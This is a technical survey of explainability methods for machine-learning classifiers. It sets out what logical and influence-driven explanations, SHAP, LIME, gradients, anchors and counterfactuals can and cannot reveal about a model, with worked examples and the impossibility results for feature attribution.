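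Zhang and Darwiche demonstrate the multi-class version on a small diagnostic network with three disease types and 18 possible inputs. The network diagnoses type 2 for a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate, and the first two findings alone guarantee that diagnosis. Changing the blood pressure to normal would produce type 1, whereas a low heart rate with low or normal blood pressure would produce type 0. An explanation of "why type 2?" can therefore differ from one of "why not type 0?".

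### Steps between input and output

Compiled explanations still mention only inputs and outputs. *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) adds the variables in between. In its example, one naive Bayes classifier predicts rain from temperature and air pressure, and a second uses that prediction, wind and temperature to decide whether to play outside.

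An influence-driven explanation takes the links along which the model computes its answer and labels each by its effect. In the strictest version, one variable supports another if changing the first to any other value would make the second's current value less probable, and attacks it if any such change would make that value more probable. A looser version compares the current value with a weighted average of the alternatives. A counterfactual version marks the links where a change would reverse the result.

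On a day with low wind, medium temperature and low pressure, the model predicts rain and advises against playing outside. The strict explanation shows that low pressure supports rain and rain supports staying in, while the wind and temperature count against staying in. LIME and SHAP link the weather readings directly to the decision and leave out rain. When Rago and colleagues used LIME to explain the rain prediction instead, it gave wind a negative contribution, although wind has no influence on rain in this model.

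In a larger medical network called Child, 64% of the influences connected one predicted variable to another, so an explanation limited to inputs and outputs would omit them. The strict explanations agreed with LIME and SHAP on only 8.3% of links in Child, but they agreed with LIME on 99.1% for the congressional votes, where the classifier has no intermediate variables. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in what the methods report, so it doesn't mean that over 90% of LIME's scores were wrong. Computing a strict explanation for Child took less time than 60 predictions, while LIME used 5,000 by default. However, strict explanations can be empty, because a variable with many possible values rarely has an effect in the same direction against all of them.

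### Descriptive accuracy

Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, turned these ideas into tests that any explanation of a probabilistic classifier can pass or fail. Descriptive accuracy means that an explanation corresponds to how the model works. They define three forms:

- Naive: for every feature in the explanation, some change to that feature alone would change the probability of the predicted class.
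- Structural: every link in the explanation is also a link in the model's own graph.
- Dialectical: if the explanation marks a feature as a reason for the result, every change to that feature alone lowers the result's probability. If it marks the feature as a reason against, every change raises it.

Neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees any of the three. In a toy model of financial news, SHAP gives currency devaluation a score of 0.03 for one prediction, even though changing that feature alone does not change the probability. The score comes from orders in which SHAP has not yet fixed the other features, as in the example from *Regional Explanations*.

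Applying LIME or SHAP step by step along the model's graph ensures structural accuracy but not the other two. Albini and colleagues measured how often the signs failed the dialectical test, over 100 inputs per dataset:

| Dataset and model | LIME | SHAP | LIME along the graph | SHAP along the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, naive Bayes | 17% | 16% | – | – |
| German, naive Bayes | 50% | 55% | – | – |
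| Child, chained Bayesian classifiers | 91% | 75% | 21% | 21% |
| Insurance, chained Bayesian classifiers | 93% | 79% | 43% | 42% |
| HELOC, chained decision trees | 98% | 94% | 82% | 78% |

These figures overstate how often a score's sign would mislead someone, because a score counts as a failure if even one alternative value has the wrong effect. For example, a positive score for a medium income counts as a failure if a high income would have been even better.

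Their remedy, DARX (dialectically accurate relational explanations), keeps only the links in the model's graph that pass the dialectical test, so it satisfies all three definitions. In a user study, 40 participants mostly expected the predicted probability to rise when the explanation gained a positive reason and to fall when it gained a negative one. This confirms that people read positive and negative reasons as intended, but it doesn't show that the explanations help them predict the model.

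DARX can also omit features that matter. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is 1, and both features are 1, changing only one doesn't change the output, so DARX returns nothing. It also cannot distinguish our two models. For the patient with E and B, it marks B as a reason for "no A" and E as a reason against it in both models. The signs are correct, but they don't show that the effect of B depends on E.

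### Interactions behind additive scores

What the signs and scores miss is an interaction, an effect of two features together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, measure it for features i and j as

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

In log-odds, this is −ln 10 for E and B in the two-cause network and 0 in the naive Bayes classifier, so one extra number distinguishes the two models.

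Gosiewska and Biecek trained a random forest on data from the Titanic and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 0.964 probability of surviving. LIME gave his age a score of −0.16 and his sex +0.41, while SHAP gave them +0.41 and −0.09. They also used Break Down, which reveals the features one at a time in a fixed order and records how the prediction changes at each step. Travelling in second class lowered the probability by 7 percentage points when it came before age and raised it by 48 points when it came after. Their own method, iBreakDown, looks for large interactions and reports the interacting features as a pair. It attributed an increase of 53.5 points to age and class together.

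To see how common this is, they applied iBreakDown to 50 inputs from each of 28 datasets, using four models per dataset, for 5,600 explanations. They write that about 71% contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036, or 36%. The share was 51% for random forests.

It was also 15% for boosted trees with a single split each, which are additive models and should have no interactions. On three datasets, iBreakDown found interactions in all 50 explanations of such a model. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. For example, if two coins scored 0 or 1 always land the same way, the function x₁ + x₂ has an average of 1, but once either coin is known to be 1, the average is already 2. The formula then gives an interaction of 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, even though the function is a plain sum.

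This happens only if v averages over inputs that share the known values. If the explainer instead overwrites the known features and leaves the others unchanged, the interaction is always zero for a sum. The output scale can also produce an interaction, since boosted classifiers are usually additive in log-odds rather than probability. A reported interaction may therefore come from the data or the scale rather than the model's formula.

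### What carries over to neural networks

The scores would be just as ambiguous for a neural network that gave the same four outputs for E and B. Unlike a Bayesian network, a neural network needs a value for every feature, so the explainer has to choose values for the missing ones. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes provable bounds on the Shapley values of neural networks, draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known features. For the two-cause network, this changes the scores on the probability scale from ±0.21 to ±0.45, partly because the drawn values produce some patients with B but no symptom, who cannot exist.

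Computing exact SHAP scores is often harder for neural networks too. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025) found that the difficulty depends on the version of SHAP, the model and the distribution of the data. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proved that computing the scores is #P-hard even for a neural network with one hidden layer and binary values.

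Exact logical explanations can in principle be extended to other kinds of models. Zhang and Darwiche cite applications of the same approach to random forests and binary neural networks. But the experiments in their 2026 paper used at most 30 features, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels.

Explanations that follow the model's steps depend most on having a readable graph. The naive and dialectical tests need only predictions, so they can apply to a neural network. The structural test needs a graph of meaningful variables, such as a Bayesian network's node for "rain", and a neural network's hidden units have no such labels. Albini and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and suggest extracting a causal model from them to supply the graph. But that graph would be another surrogate, which someone would have to check against the network.

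Even a readable graph describes only the model. Rago and colleagues warn that any bias in the training data will also appear in the influences.

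## Does a local explanation say anything about other inputs?

The two coin functions shared a prediction and an explanation but disagreed on other inputs, as did the two models of diseases A and B. A single pair like this doesn't show how much the recipient learned, because the explanation may still have ruled out most other models. Günther and colleagues therefore compare all the models the recipient considers possible before the explanation with those still possible after it.

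### What counts as informative

They represent the recipient's prior knowledge by a function class F, which contains every model the recipient considers possible. F might be all decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row, or all differentiable functions. The recipient learns the prediction f(x₀) and then the explanation, which leaves two sets:

- F_predict: the functions g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀).
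- F_explain: the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation is also correct.

For gradients and SHAP, "also correct" means that g has the same gradient or SHAP scores at x₀. An input can have many correct anchors or counterfactuals, so for these the one given only needs to be correct for g.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function in F_predict, making F_explain smaller than F_predict. An explanation made up without looking at the model is trivial, and so is one that only repeats the prediction, even though it is perfectly faithful.

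Even a non-trivial explanation can be worthless. Suppose the recipient knows the model is a decision tree of depth three. A tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero rules out the trees with a cut exactly through x₀. But moving such a cut very slightly produces a tree that is still allowed and has almost the same outputs.

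Being informative is a stricter condition. It depends on the list of outputs (g(x₁), …, g(xₙ)) that each function g gives on n other inputs x₁, …, xₙ drawn at random from the data distribution. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, some function in F_predict gives a list that no function in F_explain gives. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, the functions in both sets give the same lists.

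By this definition, the SHAP scores of the coin function x₁·x₂ are informative. Suppose F contains every real-valued function of the two coins. The prediction f(1, 1) = 1 alone does not constrain the other three outputs. Adding the two scores, both 0.375, restricts the outputs at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) to t, t and −2t for some number t. The product has t = 0, and the linear function with the same scores has t = 0.25. A recipient who also knows that the model outputs only 0 or 1 can conclude that t = 0, which determines the whole function.

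Earlier versions of the paper based their definition of an informative explanation on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels. Each of the n inputs gets a sign σᵢ = ±1 from a coin toss, and the complexity is the largest value of (1/n)·Σσᵢg(xᵢ) that any g in the class reaches, averaged over all tosses and inputs. An informative explanation had to lower this number. Any explanation that does so is also informative under the new definition, but the reverse is not true. For example, if trees of limited depth can have arbitrarily large outputs, the complexity is infinite both before and after the explanation, even when SHAP scores exclude some lists. The new definition also strengthens the negative results, because an uninformative explanation now excludes no list.

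### Gradients and the noisy line

The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(10000x) never differs from the line y = x by more than 0.01. Its slope is 1 + 100·cos(10000x), which ranges from −99 to 101. At x = 0 the slope is 101, and by x = 0.0003 it has fallen to about −98. The slope is negative at almost half of all inputs, even though the output rises from 0 to about 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. Linear extrapolation from the gradient at 0 predicts an output of 50.5 at x = 0.5, where the true output is 0.49.

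Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable and stays within some small distance of a straight line. If the model is exactly linear, the prediction and the gradient determine it completely. For a nearly linear model, a second prediction would help much more than the gradient. For example, if the model stays within 0.01 of the line, its outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 give the line's slope to within 0.02.

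The proof adds noise of the same kind on purpose. Take any function g in F_predict and any n random inputs. With probability 1, none of these inputs is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. Now change g inside the ball only:

h(x) = g(x) + (1/k)·sin(k·(∇f(x₀) − ∇g(x₀))·(x − x₀))·φ(x),

where φ is a smooth function that equals 1 at x₀ and 0 outside the ball. The sine is zero at x₀, so the prediction stays the same, but the gradient there becomes ∇f(x₀). The n outputs also stay the same, because φ is zero at all n inputs. The new function h therefore has the explanation of f and the outputs of g, so the explanation has not excluded those outputs. If g(x) = x, the required slope at 0 is 101 and k = 100, the added term is 0.01·sin(10000x) times φ, which is the noise in the example.

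A larger k makes the wiggle lower without changing its slope at x₀. For this reason, a limit on the model's steepness is not enough to make gradients informative. What the wiggle needs is a slope that changes quickly. If the gradient can change by at most β per unit of distance, then

|f(x) − f(x₀) − ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)| ≤ (β/2)·‖x − x₀‖²,

and the gradient restricts the outputs at other inputs. With f(x₀) = 0.4, a slope of 0.5 and β = 2, for example, the output 0.1 to the right of x₀ must lie between 0.44 and 0.46.

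The proofs of the other negative results use the same method. Each one changes a function to give it the required explanation, but only on a region so small that the function's outputs on the n random inputs stay the same.

### Why SHAP is no better

A gradient depends only on the model's behavior immediately around x₀, so its failure may be unsurprising. One might expect SHAP scores to reveal more, because SHAP averages the model's output over the whole data distribution.

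Günther and colleagues study the version of SHAP that most software uses, in which the hidden features vary independently of the revealed ones. Every average in the SHAP formula, except the overall average v(∅), fixes at least one feature at its value in x₀. The scores therefore depend only on v(∅) and the model's outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. With two continuous features, these inputs are the points on the horizontal and vertical lines through x₀. If the data have a probability density, a random input has zero probability of landing on either line.

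Suppose the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of some depth. For any tree g in F_predict, we can build a tree that has the SHAP scores of f and the outputs of g at the n random inputs:

1. Start with f.
2. Cut a tiny box around each of the n inputs, away from the cross, and give it the output of g there.
3. Choose another rectangle away from the cross, and shift the outputs in it until the overall average is the same as before.

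The shift can be small. If ten boxes each contain 0.01% of the data and the output rises by 1 in each, the average output rises by 0.001. Lowering the output by 0.01 in a rectangle with 10% of the data cancels this rise.

This argument doesn't apply to the coins because three of the four possible inputs share a value with (1, 1). SHAP is also informative if the recipient knows that the model is constant on each cell of a given grid and every cell has positive probability. But replacing one of the coins with a continuous feature would make the tiny boxes possible again.

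More surprisingly, SHAP scores are uninformative even for additive models, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), if each fⱼ can be a decision tree of any depth. The score of feature j in an additive model is exactly fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ, so interactions can't distort it. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, treats additive models as a case where Shapley-type scores recover the model, and questions their value once many features interact.

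Each score gives the height of one curve at a single point, relative to that curve's average, so it doesn't determine the curve's height at other points. An applicant with an income of $50,000 might learn that income added 0.2 to the model's output, but the curve could have a separate step at $50,001. The proof changes only one of f's curves, f₁. It gives f₁ a narrow step for each of the n inputs, high or low enough to produce the required output, and shifts the rest of f₁ to restore its average.

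SHAP can also fail on a known grid if the data cover only part of it. Suppose two features are the same person's height, measured twice and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. All real people lie on the diagonal of a square, but SHAP also queries the model about people who are short by one measurement and tall by the other. Let the model output 0.5 if both values are below one half and −0.5 if both are above it. Let its output be a for (short, tall) and b for (tall, short). The scores for a short person are then

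0.25 + (a − b)/4 and 0.25 − (a − b)/4.

If outputs must lie between −1 and 1, the first score can be anything from −0.25 to 0.75 without changing the prediction for any real person. The paper proves that SHAP is uninformative in this setting for a grid of any size, provided the recipient already knows that the average output is zero.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor describes a whole region, but if its precision p is below 1, a share 1 − p of the region has the other label, and the anchor does not show where. For any n random inputs in the region and any list of labels for them, a sufficiently deep tree can produce those labels and still give the anchor precision p. To build it, we put each input that should have the other label in a tiny box, so that the boxes together take up less than a share 1 − p of the region. Then we give the other label to just enough of the remaining region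 to make the precision exactly p. An anchor can therefore have a precision of 0.95 even if all n inputs have the other label.

A perfect anchor, with a precision of 1, does exclude this. It is informative for trees of any depth, as long as its region has positive probability. But sampling cannot establish that the precision is exactly 1 for a black box. If 1% of the region has the other label, 300 random inputs from it will all have the same label as x₀ about 5% of the time.

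A weak counterfactual gives the label of only one other input. A flexible model can fit that input together with any n others, so the explanation doesn't rule out any labels for the others. A strong counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to x₀ has the same label as x₀, so it is informative even for very flexible model classes, but practical search methods don't provide this guarantee. Finding the smallest change to a single feature isn't enough either, because inputs that differ from x₀ in only one feature have zero probability.

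For trees of limited depth, the positive results come from counting leaves, the end points where a tree gives its output. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and some lists of labels require all of them. If the tree must also fit a counterfactual, it needs one more leaf than it has, so it gets at least one label wrong. The proofs for SHAP and imperfect anchors are similar. Once the n inputs take up every leaf, they also determine the outputs in most of the remaining space, and those outputs may not give the average that SHAP requires or the precision that the anchor requires.

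Another way to make weak counterfactuals informative is to limit how fast the model's score f can change. If the label is the sign of the score and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, every input within |f(x′)|/L of the counterfactual x′ has the same label as x′. For a score of 0.2 and L = 2, this radius is 0.1. The recipient needs to know the score at x′, not just the label, to calculate the radius.

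| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noisy linear functions; all differentiable functions, even with limited slopes; all polynomials | Linear functions; functions with limited slopes that change at a limited rate; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees; zero-average grid functions with data on a diagonal | Trees of limited depth; functions on a known grid |
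| Anchor, precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | – | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions whose score changes at a limited rate, if the recipient also learns the score |
| Strong counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

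For trees of limited depth, some of the positive results hold only when n is large enough. More prior knowledge also does not always make an explanation more informative. A recipient who already knows that the model is linear with a gradient of (1, …, 1) learns nothing from the gradient.

### Do more explanations help?

Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number m of explained inputs. For gradients, the proof changes the function inside m small, non-overlapping balls. For SHAP, m crosses together still have zero probability. For counterfactuals, a flexible model must fit m more points.

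Anchors with overlapping regions are an exception. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. According to one anchor, the model approves 90% of the inputs from 0 to 10, and according to another, it approves 50% of those from 0 to 2. The refusals take up a total length of 1 in both intervals, so they all lie below 2. Together, the two imperfect anchors therefore guarantee approval from 2 to 10.

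Explanations that are uninformative individually can support statistical conclusions when many are collected. Someone who collects SHAP scores for 1,000 random applicants can estimate how often race gets a large score among all applicants. The estimate does not count as information in the framework, because it does not rule out any combination of outputs for particular applicants.

### Explanations with a stated range

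If recipients do not know that a model is simple, the provider can tell them where an explanation remains valid. For a gradient, the provider could give a radius r and a number δ such that the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance within r of x₀. The error bound given above then applies within that radius, with δ in place of β. The gradient alone is not informative for functions with limited slopes, but it is when provided with r and δ.

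*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) turns this idea into a document for non-experts. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. She is assuming that a higher income or balance will not hurt her chances and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that people like her would get similar advice. A weak counterfactual guarantees none of this, because it describes only a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of exactly $14,000.

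An explanation card states which conclusions about other inputs are valid. One sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, recommends that an applicant increase his savings to 100 DM. The advice holds for any larger amount and any housing situation, as long as he does not open a checking account, but a change in his job or number of dependents could alter the decision. The card also states that the model rejects similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason.

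The explanation is informative because these statements cover regions instead of single points. However, the model on this card is a decision tree, and each leaf is already such a region. For a large neural network, the provider would have to find a region and prove that the label never changes inside it, and the applicant would have to trust the result.

### How far the result reaches

The framework concerns only what an explanation establishes with certainty. The n inputs are fixed first, and the test is whether any function in the class could give them a particular list of outputs, however unlikely that function is. A 95% anchor therefore counts as uninformative for deep trees, even though a random input from its region has a 95% chance of getting the same label as x₀. Similarly, the prediction and the SHAP scores together always reveal the model's average output. If outputs lie between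 0 and 1 and the average is 0.01, at most 10% of inputs can have an output of 0.1 or more, no matter how complex the model is.

Günther and colleagues reply that people in high-stakes settings need conclusions that are safe to draw. This is convincing for an individual patient or applicant, who can't tell whether she belongs to the other 5%, but less so for a regulator who wants to know how often a model does something across a population.

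The function classes also include models that nobody would use. A recipient might reasonably expect a model that does well on new data to have a fairly simple boundary near most inputs, as Pedreschi and colleagues argued. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a bank may be unlikely to use a very strange function, but they point out that the applicant cannot be sure of this. They give an example with a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. A counterfactual suggests working more hours, but working even more hours than suggested leads to another refusal. Neither this example nor the theorems show how common such cases are.

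Another objection is that a local explanation should only give the reasons for one decision, so it need not provide information about other inputs. Günther and colleagues respond that it would be very hard, or even impossible, to judge explanations formally if each one were considered in isolation. They also note that all the common explainers probe the model at other inputs, so an explanation must depend on what the model does there. But an applicant who can match a counterfactual exactly does not need to know about any other input, as long as the bank keeps the same model.

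The paper deals with tabular data. Its theorems also apply formally to images, as lists of pixel values, but it does not examine what they mean in practice for image classifiers. It mentions that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while people can often interpret the gradients of classifiers trained to resist small changes to the input.

Even a formally informative explanation may be of little use. The slope of the noisy line changes by at most 1,000,000 per unit of distance, so the line belongs to a class for which gradients are informative. But 0.001 away from x = 0, this bound guarantees only that the output is within 0.5 of 0.101. For trees of depth 20, the proof that weak counterfactuals are informative requires at least 1,048,575 other inputs. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much information an explanation provides.

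In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) instead measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions on average. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and skipping it is worth a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1. The doctor should order it when the probability of disease is above ε, so information is useful only if it sometimes moves the probability across that threshold.

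Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has the patient's features and the model's prediction, because the explainer computes it from these. It can help only people who do not make full use of that information. Using chest X-ray data, they also compared how much different explanations conveyed about the disease on their own. The most similar patient with a different predicted label conveyed more than LIME or SHAP scores did, although such a patient is only a weak counterfactual. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern the model's other outputs, not the patient's disease. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

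## Can feature scores answer the questions people put to them?

People usually consult an explainer to answer a specific question. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of repayment, and a developer may want to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. An explanation can be informative, in that it rules out some behaviour elsewhere, without answering either question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether feature scores can answer such questions.

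Both questions concern the model's behaviour near an input x, within a distance δ that the person asking chooses. For an income, δ might be $5,000. The applicant asks whether the output increases or decreases as the feature increases over that range, which Bilodeau and colleagues call the recourse task. The developer asks whether the output varies with the feature at all over that range, which they call the spurious features task.

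### The questions as hypothesis tests

In the spurious features task, the null hypothesis is that the model is constant in the feature near x, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. A test takes the feature scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure its quality:

- Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true.
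- Sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false.

Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases, each the lowest value over all the models to which it applies. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A test that ignores the feature scores and rejects at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two numbers add up to 1 for any such random test, whatever its rejection rate, so a useful test needs a higher sum.

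The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies additive completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Additive completeness means the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output on the baseline inputs. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-feature curves, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), the score of feature j equals the score the method gives to the curve fⱼ alone. Together, the two properties imply that the score of feature j in these models is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ on the baseline.

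There are also two assumptions. The class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, as it does for ordinary neural networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). And some of the baseline inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood of x that the question is about. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every test based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

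No such test is therefore guaranteed to do better than the coin.

### Why the scores leave the answer open

If a model has one feature and is explained at x = 1 with the single baseline input 0, completeness alone determines the score, which is f(1) − f(0). The score is 0 for both f(x) = sin(2πx) and f(x) = −sin(2πx). But their slopes at x = 1 are 2π and −2π, so a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second. The constant function f(x) = 0 also has a score of 0, although it ignores the feature.

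A non-zero score can be just as misleading, since small changes to the feature may not affect the output. The function min(x, 0.75) gets a score of 0.75 at x = 1, yet it is flat from x = 0.75 upwards.

The sine curve may look like an unusual model, but one bend is enough. Let δ be 0.25, and compare two models:

- The first is the straight line x − 1, which rises everywhere.
- The second rises from −1 at x = 0 to 0.25 at x = 0.75, then falls with a slope of −1.

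Both models output −1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, so they have the same prediction and the same score of +1. Between x = 0.75 and x = 1.25, however, the first model's output rises and the second's falls. Increasing the feature because its score is positive would therefore help an applicant under the first model but hurt them under the second.

The bound follows from such a pair. Suppose both models have the same scores, but the null hypothesis is true of only one. A test uses only the scores, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability r for both models. Its specificity is then at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r, so the two add up to at most 1.

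Bilodeau and colleagues can find a pair for a model with many features by changing one curve in a sum, as in the proof for additive models. They give the curve any shape near x and adjust it farther away until its baseline average gives the required score. The second assumption is there because this adjustment needs baseline inputs outside the neighbourhood. The other features' scores don't change, because of linearity.

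The theorem limits what a person can infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores, but some later papers misstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which studies how retraining a model changes feature rankings, presents it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

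One response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. This removes an obstacle, since the plain gradient, which is linear but not complete, distinguishes the two sine functions. But the gradient describes only an infinitely small step, which can reveal little about a step of useful size, as the noisy line showed. Linearity alone also does not guarantee informative scores, since a method that gives every feature a score of 0 is linear.

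### A decisive feature with a score of zero

The developer's question can go wrong even with exact SHAP scores on a table of 12 rows. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student takes part in. The model uses honours status, type of household and field of study:

| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours, either household | 1 | 1 | 1 |
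| Not honours, urban | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Not honours, non-urban | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model predicts 1 for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Changing the household, the field or both leaves the prediction at 1, but changing honours status can alter it. If all 12 combinations of feature values are equally likely, the SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, about 0.08 for the urban household and −0.5 for sciences.

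The weighted average over all the orders is exactly zero because increases and decreases in the prediction cancel. Honours status lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1 when it comes first, and raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1 when it comes last.

As in the example from *Regional Explanations*, the scores make sense as a comparison with the average case, but the developer can't tell from them which features this student's prediction depends on.

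In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) answer two other possible objections to the example, that it treats class labels as numbers and that it is rare. They show that arbitrarily many yes/no classifiers have misleading scores, and that the problem also occurs in models with real-valued outputs, including models with limited slopes and models that are differentiable any number of times. In one model with two yes/no features, the feature that can change the output gets a score of 0, while the irrelevant one gets a score of α, which can be arbitrarily large. Smoothness therefore doesn't rule out misleading scores, but these results don't show how often such scores occur in models people use.

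The same three researchers propose a new definition of the scores in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. One possible repair uses an indicator from their earlier paper. It equals 1 where the output is the same as at x, or close to it, and 0 where it changes. In the college example, the Shapley values for this indicator are 0.5 for honours status and 0 for the other two features, as they should be. But the repair helps the developer and not the applicant, because the indicator doesn't record whether the output went up or down. For example, sin(2πx) and −sin(2πx) would still have the same score at x = 1.

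### Do trained networks behave this badly?

A worst-case theorem needs only one bad pair of models for each set of scores. If training rarely produces such models, a test with no guarantee could still be right nearly all the time. Günther and colleagues respond to a similar objection by pointing out that their negative results hold for whole classes of models, not just contrived examples. That is only a partial answer, because trained models may be a small part of the class.

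We could instead ask how tests perform on average. Bilodeau and colleagues include an average-case result for polynomials. Any such result depends on how likely each polynomial is, and quadratics are enough to show how much. Again let x = 1 and the baseline be 0, and write the model as

f(x) = a(2x − x²) + b(x² − x).

The quadratic's score is a and its slope at x = 1 is b, so every combination of score and slope is possible. If a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the sign of the score matches the sign of the slope half the time. If we instead write the quadratic as c₁x + c₂x² and draw c₁ and c₂ independently from a standard normal distribution, the signs match about 90% of the time. The class of models is the same in both cases and the worst-case guarantee is equally uninformative, but in the second case an applicant would have good reason to trust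 the sign.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested which case is closer to real networks. They repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy and computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features. They then compared the scores with how the network's output actually behaved. For the recourse task, they checked whether it was increasing or decreasing, and for the spurious features task, whether it was flat or varying. Their data included the TensorFlow wine quality dataset, which they used to illustrate the recourse task, and the CIFAR-10 photographs, which they used for the spurious features task.

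The tests' sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1, as they would for a coin flip. Their accuracy was also no better than random guessing. The baseline for accuracy may be higher than 50%, because one answer may be more common than the other. If the output increases in 90% of cases, always answering "increases" is right 90% of the time, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe this result as what the theory prescribes, which understates its importance. The theorem would still be true if the tests had failed on one strange network and succeeded on all the others. Instead, the tests did about as badly as a coin flip on networks trained in the ordinary way. This is separate evidence, and it is probably more worrying for a practitioner than the theorem. It answers the objection only for the networks, features and baselines in the experiments, because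 other networks could be smoother or could respond to a feature in only one direction.

Knowledge of that kind would make the scores useful again. If a developer builds a model so that its output never falls as income rises, the direction of income's effect is known in advance. A limit on curvature can also be enough. For one feature, let D be the distance from a lower baseline to x, and suppose the output's slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. A score above βD²/2 then guarantees that the output is rising at x.

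For sin(2πx), β is about 39.5. With the baseline at 0, the score would have to exceed 19.7, which is impossible because the function stays between −1 and 1. With the baseline at 0.9, the threshold drops to 0.197 and the score at x = 1 is 0.588, so the score establishes that the output is rising. The theorem no longer applies because this baseline is inside the neighbourhood the applicant is asking about. But the score is then just the difference between two nearby outputs, which anyone with access to the model could find by querying it twice.

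### Asking the model directly

Switching to another attribution method does not obviously solve the problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report choices such as the baseline and the path. The checklist would help explain why two methods disagree, but it would not help with the two sine functions, because every entry could be the same for both.

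Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the question and querying the model until the answers settle it. For the sine functions, comparing the outputs at 1 and 1.01 is enough. Between those points, the output changes by about +0.063 for one function and −0.063 for the other.

Testing whether the model ignores a feature takes more queries, because the output might change only in a small part of the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, a test for one feature can have a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity that approaches 1 as queries increase.

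Suppose the output differs from f(x) by at least ε somewhere within δ of x. It cannot return to f(x) in a distance shorter than ε/L, so it must differ from f(x) on at least a share ε/(2Lδ) of the neighbourhood. With L = 10, δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this share is 1 in 40. The probability that 120 random queries would all miss such a difference and return f(x) is then below 5%. About 40 evenly spaced queries would be certain to detect it.

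The number of evaluations needed grows quickly when several features may change together. If L limits the change in the output whenever no feature moves by more than one unit, the same calculation gives a guaranteed share of 1 in 40 for one feature, 1 in 1,600 for two, and about 1 in 10 quadrillion for 10. Exact SHAP also needs many more evaluations as features are added, though the growth is less steep. With 10 features there are 1,024 sets of features to reveal, and averaging over 20 baseline inputs for each set takes 20,480 evaluations. Neither approach scales to an image with thousands of pixels unless the question is narrower, such as whether covering one watermark changes the label.

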